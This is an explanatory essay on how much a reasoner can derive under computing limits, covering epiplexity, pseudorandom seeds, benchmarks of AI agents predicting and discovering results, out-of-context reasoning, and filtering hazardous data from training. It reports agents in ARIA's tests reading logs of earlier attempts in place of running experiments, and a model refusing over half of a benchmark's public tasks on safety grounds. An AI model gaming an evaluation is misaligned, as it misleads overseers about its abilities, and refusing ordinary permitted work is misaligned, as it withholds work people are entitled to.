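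This measure depends on what the reasoner knows but not on how long the program runs. The prime factors of a huge number have a small conditional complexity given the number, because a program that tries every divisor is short, even if it takes a very long time to run. In effect, the measure is how much more information a reasoner with *y* and unlimited computing power would need.

Yilun Xu and colleagues included the reasoner's limits in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Surprise here means an outcome's information in bits, −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the method gave it. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ be the average surprise about *Y* under the best method in $\mathcal V$ that uses *X*, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ the same without *X*. The usable information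 that *X* has about *Y* is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

For example, suppose someone multiplies two random 125-digit primes. Let *X* be the product and *Y* the last digit of the smaller prime. *Y* is 1, 3, 7 or 9 with about equal probability, so there are two bits of uncertainty about it without *X*. An observer with unlimited computing power can factor *X*, which therefore gives that observer two bits of usable information about *Y*. For an observer with a laptop and one second, *X* has practically none, as far as anyone knows. The last digit of *X* doesn't help, because it leaves all four possibilities equally likely.

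Now suppose that someone with a computing cluster factors the product and adds the factors to *X*. The laptop user can then read off the digit, so the other person's work has raised the usable information from about zero to two bits. In the classical theory this can't happen, because calculating something from *X* never adds information to it.

### Structure and apparent randomness

We have to choose *Y* before we can calculate usable information. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure, without choosing *Y* first, what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They also wanted to separate patterns from noise.

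Their definition starts from data *X* of *n* bits and a time limit *T*. They consider every program *P* that can, within the limit, both calculate the probability of any given string and generate strings with those probabilities. From these they choose the program *P*\* that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. For the chosen program, the two terms have names of their own:

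$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

$S_T$ is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. $H_T$ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer. A string of coin tosses has a lot of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats all strings as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

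No one can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Roughly, epiplexity is high if a network keeps getting better at predicting the data over a long training run. By this estimate, a collection of web text had more epiplexity than a collection of chess games, and a collection of small images had the least, with over 99 percent of its information looking random.

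The researchers use these measures to explain three apparent paradoxes. In each, a statement that holds for unlimited observers misleads everyone else.

- *Deterministic processes cannot create information.* Yet the program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and a training procedure, both of which take little space to describe. An unlimited reasoner could rerun the training at no cost, but any other reasoner gains a great deal from having the result.
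- *The order of the data does not matter.* Yet it is easy to predict a product after seeing its two prime factors, and hard to predict the factors after seeing the product. In an experiment with chess games, models that saw the final position first and then had to predict the moves learned more structure than models that saw the moves first. They were also better, after some further training, at judging who was ahead in a position.
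- *A model that imitates data can learn only the process that produced it.* Yet the author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit before writing the clues, whereas a reader who wants to predict the name has to work backwards from them.

The researchers tested the last of these with rule 30. They filled a row of 32 cells at random and ran the rule for four steps. A language model then had to predict the final row from the starting row with its first *h* cells hidden. If no cells are hidden, the model only has to apply the rule four times. Otherwise, it can try all 2<sup>*h*</sup> ways of filling the hidden cells and rule out candidates as it receives more of the final row.

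The models' average surprise over the whole final row fell to *h* bits. It can't go lower, because the hidden cells amount to *h* coin tosses that the model can't know beforehand. The models made up for the missing knowledge with computing, but the amount needed to get down to *h* bits grew exponentially with *h*, as we would expect if each extra hidden cell doubles the number of candidates.

### A long string from a short seed

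Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a seed of 20 random bits into a string of a million bits, and that each of the 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) possible seeds gives a different string. For an observer with unlimited computing power who knows the generator's program, the string then holds only 20 bits of information.

The seed is short enough that an ordinary computer can try every possible one. At a billion seeds a second, the search takes about a millisecond. The first 40 bits of the string are enough to identify the right seed, since the chance that at least one wrong seed also matches them is about one in a million. The observer can then predict the remaining 999,960 bits with confidence.

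A person who runs the program by hand, at a minute per seed, would need nearly two years without a break to try all million seeds. In an hour, they can try only 60 and will almost certainly not find the right one. For an observer with that hour limit, the string still holds very nearly a million bits, about the same as a million coin tosses.

A longer seed puts computers in the same position as the person working by hand:

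| Bits in the seed | Possible seeds | Time to try them all, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 years |
| 80 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 38 million years |
| 128 | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> years |

At 128 bits, even a billion such computers would need hundreds of times the age of the universe. The string therefore holds about a million bits for any real observer, though only 128 for one with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that if no polynomial-time method can tell a generator's output from coin tosses, the output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. Its ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed.

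Knowing part of the seed reduces the search by a definite amount. If the seed has *k* bits and the reasoner already knows *j* of them, the number of seeds left to try is

$$2^{\,k-j}$$

Each known bit halves the work. A reasoner who knows 88 of the 128 bits has 40 left to find, which takes 18 minutes instead of 10<sup>22</sup> years. Those 88 bits fit into 11 letters of ordinary computer text.

All this assumes that trying seeds is the best available method. Nobody has proved this for any generator, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. If someone finds a weakness in a generator, its strings will stop looking random to everyone who learns of the weakness, and a description of it will be another piece of knowledge that replaces computing.

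### What removing one document does

Suppose that a developer wants to keep a model from working out the 900,000th bit of such a string. The training data contain a description of the generator, a document with the seed, and another with the first page of the string. The developer deletes the string itself and wonders whether to delete the other documents too. The work that the model has to do depends on what is left:

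| What remains besides the generator | Runs of the generator, 20-bit seed | Runs of the generator, 128-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| The seed and the first page | 1 | 1 |
| The seed only | 1 | 1 |
| The first page only | Up to 1 million | Up to 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Neither | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If the seed remains, deleting the first page changes nothing. The effect of deleting the seed depends on its length and on whether the first page remains. If the page remains and the seed was short, working out the bit takes up to a million times more work, which adds only a millisecond on a computer. If the seed was long, the bit is out of a computer's reach even with the page. If the page is already gone, no amount of reasoning will recover the bit once the seed is deleted, because nothing left in the data distinguishes one seed from another.

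Copies make this harder to judge. If two documents contain the seed, a developer who tests deleting them one at a time will see no effect, even though the bit could no longer be worked out if both were deleted. Real training data contain many such overlaps, and language models can sometimes infer a removed fact from traces that remain in other documents.

A document's value for deriving a given fact therefore depends on what else the reasoner knows. Deleting Boolos's article from a model's training data would hardly increase the computing needed to reach his conclusion, because thousands of textbooks explain induction and a model that has learned it can rebuild the short proof. The computing needed might increase enormously without any explanation of induction in the data, but deleting them all would also ruin the model's mathematics. The ideas that save the most computing are often general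 ones like induction, and the proposed filtering rule would keep them all.

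## Which facts need an experiment, however good the reasoner?

Once a pseudorandom string and its seed are both gone from the training data, even unlimited computing can't recover them. Information theory can measure how much is missing. The *remaining uncertainty* of a fact *f* is the uncertainty that an unlimited reasoner still has after drawing every conclusion that its prior knowledge *K* supports. If *K* leaves several possible answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

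$$H(f \mid K) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A randomly set six-digit lock has a million equally likely codes, so the sum is log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. More thinking can't reduce this figure, because the definition already allows for unlimited thinking.

Observation can reduce it, but only so far. Let *O* be whatever the reasoner observes. On average, *O* cannot remove more uncertainty about *f* than the reasoner had about *O* beforehand:

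$$H(f \mid K) - H(f \mid K, O) \le H(O \mid K)$$

To be certain of the code, the reasoner must reduce the second term to zero, which takes at least 20 bits of observation. Being right 90 percent of the time still takes at least about 17.5 bits.

Many observations carry far less information than they could. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit on average, and only if both answers are equally likely. "Is the code below 500,000?" splits the codes evenly, and twenty questions of this kind are enough to find any code. Trying a code on the lock is also a yes-or-no question, but the answer is almost certainly no, so the first try gives only about 0.00002 bits. At ten seconds per attempt, trying every code takes about 116 days. But if each dial clicks audibly at the right digit, a burglar needs to listen at no more than 60 positions, which takes ten minutes at the same speed.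 The 20 bits are a minimum, and the reasoner's experimental access *E* determines how much more work the lock takes in practice.

### Measuring instead of calculating

By contrast, if quantum mechanics determines a pure compound's melting point, and *K* contains the laws and the compound's structure, the remaining uncertainty is zero. People measure the melting point only to avoid the calculation. So even if scientists always measure something, it may not need an experiment in principle.

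A small change to the question can make an experiment necessary. Even a perfect calculation from a chemical formula can give the wrong melting point for the powder in a particular jar. Impurities usually lower a melting point, and the formula on the label doesn't show how impure the powder is, so someone has to test it.

### From a million candidates to ten

Now suppose the lock's owner once mentioned that the code is both a perfect square and a perfect cube. Only ten codes qualify: 000000, 000001, 000064 and so on up to 531441. Anyone who remembers the remark and does a little arithmetic can open the lock in at most 100 seconds instead of 116 days.

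For an unlimited reasoner, only about 3.3 bits of uncertainty remained once the owner spoke, because it would have seen immediately which ten codes qualified. To a person who hasn't done the arithmetic, a million codes still seem possible. Reasoning can narrow the million to ten, but it can't determine which of the ten is correct.

A reasoner can therefore list the candidates without knowing which one is right. The list can still be very useful, as in screening candidate materials, because it determines how many experiments are needed. A fact is not out of reach just because the last step in establishing it takes an experiment.

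### Yudkowsky's falling apple

Researchers disagree about how far a very good reasoner could get with very few observations. In 2008 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story in which stars begin to flicker, sending about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people on Earth have 4,194,304 bits, and they see from regular repetitions that the bits form a grid. After studying it for ten years, they have two main theories: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton. A second grid fits the first theory, with the objects slightly moved, and contradicts the automaton theories. A third gives them information about acceleration. From the fifth grid on, the pictures look almost exactly as they expected.

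Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and be directly considering it, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". A summary posted with a rerun of *That Alien Message* makes the more modest claim that a huge team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

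Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of information cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. His best argument is that this limit still lets a reasoner learn a great deal from very little data. Twenty halvings reduce a million equally likely hypotheses to about one, and a single picture contains millions of bits, while the basic laws of physics fit on a few pages. He also allows for redundancy, since a message that repeats itself contains no more information than its compressed version.

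In a 2023 reply, titotal, the computational physicist who also made the band-gap argument, agreed that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. An AI might well work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates steadily. After that, each frame adds less, and the twenty-first shows almost nothing new.

The frames also fail to show *why* the apple accelerates. Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other, but titotal lists others that fit equally well:

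- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything.
- Objects are attracted to the ground by some unseen property, like electric charge.
- Objects simply accelerate unless something stops them.

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence isn't enough to tell which of several theories is right. More computing cannot help if the theories predict the same frames.

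Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a calculation error, but no webcam could detect either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force than their attraction does. As titotal points out, nobody does an experiment that can measure this attraction by accident. To measure it between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a lead ball of about 160 kilograms, a balance that twists in response to tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

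Some readers of the reply thought that the shadows on the apple and the bending of light in its water droplets might reveal more about physics than the fall titotal had examined. But titotal's example pictures were computer-generated, and the software that made them didn't include Newtonian gravity or general relativity. One reader replied that even a fake apple is evidence about the laws of the world it comes from, because that world must contain someone who makes such pictures. Another pointed out that a complete explanation of the frames has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws. The description of those objects may be much longer than the laws, so the simplest explanation overall might combine the wrong laws with a simpler scene.

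Much of the disagreement comes from reading the claim differently. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would *consider* general relativity, which titotal takes to mean that it would give the theory a decently high probability, since even a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations. The weaker claim, that the theory would be among the hypotheses it lists, is plausible, because a reasoner with enough computing power can list a great many simple laws without seeing any frames. The stronger claim fails because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in a million needs 20 bits of evidence in its favour to reach even odds, and only observations about which the rival theories disagree can provide them. A picture may contain millions of bits, but even a billion frames of falling apples provide practically no evidence about whether the cause is Newton's attraction or an accelerating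 spaceship.

### Predicting results from the literature

Real researchers and language models start with a large scientific literature instead of three frames. One test of how much this helps is to ask them to predict experimental results they haven't seen.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test of 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers, each paired with a version in which the result has been changed. Fifteen language models picked the real summary 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists. The models did much worse when they saw only the passage that differed between the two versions, so they were also using the background and methods. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the papers.

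Choosing between two versions involves at most one bit of uncertainty. If we treat all of a forecaster's answers as equally reliable, an accuracy of 81.4 percent removes about 0.3 bits, and 63.4 percent removes about 0.05. Scientists planning a study face a much harder problem because they aren't given two possible results, one of which is correct. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) also found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order did very well on BrainBench. The results of neuroscience studies evidently follow patterns that a model can learn, but a high score doesn't show that the model reasoned from the method to the result.

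Wen, Si and colleagues tested how much a change in *K* matters in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). The task was to predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on a set of tests. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. After further training on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and with a tool for finding relevant papers, it was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer ones. On 45 pairs that experts also judged, the system was right on 64.4 percent, and the majority view of five experts was right on 48.9 percent. The difference is only seven pairs, so the result on the full set is stronger evidence. The trained system was also right on 63.6 percent of comparisons from unpublished projects, which it could not have seen.

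Scores are lower on harder questions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked everyone to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated highest. They averaged about 20 percent overall, so at most a quarter of the questions can have been in the top group. The models' accuracy was around 20 percent whatever rating they gave, which made their ratings nearly useless. But they too did better on the questions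 the experts had rated as feasible. So people who know a field can often tell which of its results follow from what is already known, even though they cannot predict most of the results.

Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. Even supplying facts that a model could already recall tended to help, which suggests that some of its errors came from not using those facts.

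### How much more computing helps

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models far more resources. Each agent, a model that can use tools and work unsupervised, had up to eight hours to search the web, write code and run simulations. It then ranked a set of experiments by outcome, such as chemical reactions by yield. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best adjusted score, 0.478, but refused more than half of the 100 public tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all of them and averaged 0.431 at its medium effort setting.

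Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort to the maximum made its runs nearly five times as long but did not improve its score. The agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements. One reason is that the agents tended to assume steady trends. A quarter of their rankings rose or fell almost steadily with a condition such as temperature, compared with 11 percent of the measured rankings. The scores probably understate how predictable ordinary experiments are, because the researchers avoided results that simply followed a trend and selected tasks partly by how GPT-6 Astra did in trial runs.

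In 16 further tasks based on unpublished experiments, success depended heavily on what the agents had to predict. Every configuration ranked ten battery electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conduct ions, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. Scores for ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand were only between −0.55 and 0.07. So a model may be able to work out one property of a liquid but need an experiment to determine another.

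Even a mediocre ranking saves some experiments. The median run on the public tasks put 64 percent of pairs in the right order. With 16 candidates, a typical number for these tasks, testing in random order takes 8.5 tests on average to reach the best one. A ranking that gets 64 percent of the relevant pairs right lowers that to about 6.4.

Poor predictions alone don't show whether a model lacks knowledge, a good method, or information that only the experiment can supply. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to separate these possibilities for machine learning experiments. Models read a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, then predicted its score. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608 on the researchers' scale. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training.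 From the spread of the results, they calculated that even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models had closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of it by October 2030.

The last 0.211 is a direct estimate of the uncertainty that remains for a reasoner who doesn't know the random numbers. Training a network is a calculation, so running a machine learning experiment can be the same as computing the answer. An unlimited reasoner who knew the random numbers could therefore calculate the result exactly.

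Better judgement also reduces the number or length of experiments needed. In the main part of their study, Jaffe and Sherburn had models design experiments and learn from the results, while a separate model wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts and used 2.3 times less computing on experiments, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

### Discovering hidden rules

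To test whether AI agents can learn something new from experiments, researchers need rules the agents can't have read about. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA, a British public funder of research, describes building five simulated worlds with invented laws of chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules and a few instruments. ARIA's system, Albert, had up to 24 hours to choose experiments, run them and propose a theory. Different parts of Albert suggested hypotheses, picked one to test and carried out the experiment.

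With GPT-5.5 as its underlying model, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the rules in the cause-and-effect world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all of the causal ones. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and some rules were not found by any model that ARIA tried.

These scores are generous because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize wrong rules. An agent that submitted ten guesses, five of them right, could get full marks without knowing which five were right. In early runs, some agents also looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until ARIA blocked their access. A record of an experiment can replace doing the experiment, which is why published measurements matter so much to what a model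 can work out.

In a second test, Albert had to combine 40 base compounds into the best possible material, and lost points for every experiment. ARIA let some versions write their own programs or remember good strategies from earlier runs. Neither automatically helped much, and writing programs sometimes led to long detours.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, where an agent releases particles and watches how they move. To pass, the agent had to predict new movements accurately and describe the physics correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt, and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36 percent of the worlds in five attempts. A law can fit the observations very well and still have the wrong explanation,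 which is underdetermination in practice.

Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the computer placed the particles at random. For the open-source models, choosing made little difference. When the strongest agents failed, it was mostly because they had not experimented enough. In one world the force changed over time, and an agent that took measurements at too few moments missed the change. Worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions were also especially hard.

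*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a similar test, NewtonBench, which alters familiar laws of physics so that agents can't just recall them. According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models solved about 30 percent of its complex tasks, and even slight noise in the observations halved their performance.

### When a model can order experiments

Simulated experiments are fast and cheap, and their instruments work. Researchers are making some of them more realistic. *ChemWorld* (2026) lists simulated laboratories in which agents practise handling materials and instruments, and a test in which they search for new materials on a fixed budget. Tu and colleagues note that agents have also planned and carried out real chemical syntheses, and that laboratories have confirmed designs produced by teams of agents.

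A-Lab, an early automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders and software to choose what to try next. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed that the compounds were new and criticised the automated analysis of the samples. Experimental access includes being able to interpret the results correctly, as well as having robots to produce them.

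Connecting a model to such a laboratory changes *E* and leaves *K* and *C* as they were. The model can then order a test to find a melting point it could not calculate. The number of experiments still matters, because a cleverer model doesn't make a furnace heat faster. At A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, working through a million candidate compounds would take about 800 years, while ten would take about three days.

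Some facts can't be recovered even with a well-equipped laboratory. If a developer deletes a compound's melting point and the random code to a particular lock from a model's training data, a model with a laboratory can recover the melting point with one experiment, because every pure sample of the same form melts at the same temperature. But no experiment on other locks will reveal the code, because it was chosen at random for that one lock.

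## What do language models recover after facts are removed from their training data?

A developer who deletes a fact from a model's training data usually leaves hints behind. For example, a compound's melting point may be gone while other documents still mention that the compound stays solid in boiling water. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can combine such hints to work out a harmless hidden fact, the identity of a city with a made-up name.

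### Finding a city from distances

The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had already learned a lot of geography, and *fine-tuned* it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples gave only distances and compass directions between well-known cities and five places with names like "City 50337", which one example put 16,900 km from Sydney. The five places were really Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single example revealed much about a place's location, and added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. Training used each of the 25,225 examples (5,045 per place) once.

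Then the researchers asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people commonly ate there. The prompts contained no distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Ten models were trained this way, each with different code names and a different order of examples. They could name Paris, and they consistently beat the baseline, which was how often they gave the same answer for a random code name.

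A person could solve this puzzle with a globe and some string. All the points at a given distance from Sydney form a circle. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance normally shows which of the two is right. Allowing for the random errors, a careful reasoner might want ten distances. The models had 5,045 per city, and their predictions of new distances to faraway cities were still off by 283 km on average. (The researchers did not try to find out how few examples would have been enough.)

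*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines this ability as reaching a conclusion that requires reasoning when none of the reasoning is in the text the model is given. The reasoning happens inside the network, either while the model answers or earlier, during training. Treutlein and colleagues think that in their case most of it happened during training. When they instead put up to 200 of the examples into GPT-3.5's prompt, again without written reasoning, it did worse on every task. A model that can't identify the city with the distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them when asked.

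The other four tasks needed no geography. In one, models were trained on single tosses of several coins and could then say which coins were biased. No single toss shows this, but after 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the share of heads is nearly always between 60 and 80 percent. In another task, models trained on pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6 could state the function that connects them (divide by three and round down) and compute its inverse. A harder version mixed the outputs of two functions and did not name the mixture. The last task hid several values, each 0 or 1, and revealed only whether various sums of them were odd or even.

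GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. GPT-3.5 never learned some functions, and smaller models were especially unreliable when the hidden structure was complex. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether the ability extends to more complicated facts.

Their task was also much easier than recovering a deleted fact from a filtered corpus. Each city had thousands of examples in nearly the same format, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing else. In a filtered corpus, hints about a deleted fact are usually few and scattered among billions of unrelated documents. *K* also lacked only the link between a code name and a city. Everything else about Paris was still in the weights, so a model that had made the link could also answer the question about food.

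### Explanations and chains of facts

Later experiments tested other kinds of inference. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can infer an explanation from facts it saw only in training. They invented three chatbots: Pangolin, which always answers in German; Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbots but included no conversations with them. Then they showed it a conversation in the style of one chatbot, as if it had written the replies itself, and asked for its name.

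After German replies, GPT-4o often gave the name Pangolin. It mostly failed to name the other two, and replies full of vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. It was better at describing its behavior, which it could do by reading the conversation. In a second experiment, earlier training on the descriptions made it easier to teach GPT-4o to talk like Axolotl. So the facts were in the weights and had some effect, even when the model couldn't use them to find the name.

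Models also draw conclusions about themselves that nobody has written down. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two cases from 2025. In one, researchers trained models to write insecure code without any comment on what the models were doing, and the models could later state that their code was insecure. In the other, a model trained to answer with nineteenth-century names for birds behaved in general as if it came from the nineteenth century.

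Many removed facts would take several steps to rebuild, and results on these facts depend heavily on the model. Evans gives an example of what researchers call a two-hop question: who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? A model that answers immediately has to find the year, 1989, internally and then use it to find the winner, Camilo José Cela.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts so that they could not have already seen the answers. The models failed to combine two facts when they had learned both in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one was ordinary knowledge from pretraining. The question about food in City 50337 is of this easier type, since only the link to Paris was new. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, used simpler relations.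 Its models learned in training that *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*, then had to judge whether *a* is less than *c*. Performance changed with the complexity of the task.

Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post, Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing out any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent. The extra hop cut Gemini's accuracy by a bit less than half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters.

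Small models can barely do this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, and three said that someone was born in the same year as one of those people. The last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no model reliably beat guessing among the three years, although all of them could repeat a year that the text stated directly. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models were failing only to combine two of them.

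All these experiments prevent the model from writing out its reasoning, to find out what happens inside the network. A model that can first write "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" turns a two-hop question into two easy ones. Failure at latent reasoning therefore shows that the model needs a bigger budget *C* than a single immediate answer provides, not that it can't derive the fact.

### Training from scratch without the material

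Treutlein and colleagues added hints to a model that was already trained. Filtering trials instead remove material before training and test what the model lacks without it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. For the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that contained at least two terms from their list. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main part of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text.

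They tested the models on a benchmark of four-way multiple-choice questions about specialised biology, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model got about 50 percent right, while the filtered ones scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, with no noticeable loss of general ability. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 50 percent means it knows about a third of them. Filtering removed nearly all of that knowledge, and the models didn't rebuild it from the ordinary biology they had kept.

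But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering had removed premises from the reasoner's *K* but left its ability to reason from them intact. Anyone who puts the premises back, by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine, gets much of the benefit of the unfiltered model.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect. They compared pairs of medium-sized models, one trained on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data. At their chosen setting, filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 percent and caused no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge. Anthropic described this as a 33 percent reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and filtering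 removed 2.9 of those points.

On the same assumption about guessing, the unfiltered model knew only about 12 percent of the answers and the filtered one about 8 percent, so there was little to remove and about two thirds of it remained. The filtered model could have learned these answers from facts that the classifier missed, inferred them, or used general chemistry to rule out a wrong option or two. A multiple-choice score doesn't distinguish between these. Classifier quality was certainly part of the problem. The classifier that did best on a set of sample documents didn't help at all when the researchers combined it with their main filter, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering.

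The largest public example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reuters reported in October that Moonshot had removed data related to hacking from the model's training while keeping general programming skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. It failed twice as often as that version but still beat its predecessor.

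A model that programs very well presumably needs few specialised documents to spot a flaw in a program, since the task mostly requires understanding what the code does. If so, filtering removed documents that made the skill easier to learn, but the model could still learn it from the rest of the training data. Moonshot may also have missed much of the relevant text when filtering, and its two scores are consistent with either explanation.

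### Estimating the cost in computing

The multiple-choice scores measure how much a model knows, but not how much work it would take to make up for what is missing. Rathi and Radford tried to measure that work in units of computation. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

Their measure starts from *loss*, which is how poorly a model predicts each token of a text, on average. They trained unfiltered models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss on medical articles. On a graph with logarithmic scales, loss falls in a nearly straight line as the computing used in training increases. They used this line to estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's medical loss. The filtered model's *slowdown* is the computing used to train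 it divided by that estimate.

To use invented numbers, suppose an unfiltered model gains one point in medicine for each tenfold increase in computing, while a filtered model needs a hundredfold increase for each point.

| Computing used | Unfiltered model's points | Filtered model's points | Computing an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
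| 10,000 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The slowdown grows with scale because the filtered model learns medicine more slowly and falls further behind. Catching up takes even more computing than the slowdown suggests. In the second row, the slowdown is 100-fold, but the filtered model would need 100,000,000 units of computing to reach four points, which is 10,000 times what it has used.

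Rathi and Radford found the same pattern. The slowdown rose with model size, reaching about 30-fold for their largest models when they filtered whole documents and over 7,000-fold when they replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker. By a common rule of thumb, the compute needed to train a model efficiently grows with the square of its size, so a 30-fold slowdown means that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

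The figure of 7,000 is less certain. By the same rule, it corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters, much smaller than any in the experiment, so it seems to be extrapolated from the results of larger models. Still, the filtered model must have done worse on medical text than the smallest unfiltered model, which used roughly a 900th of the computing.

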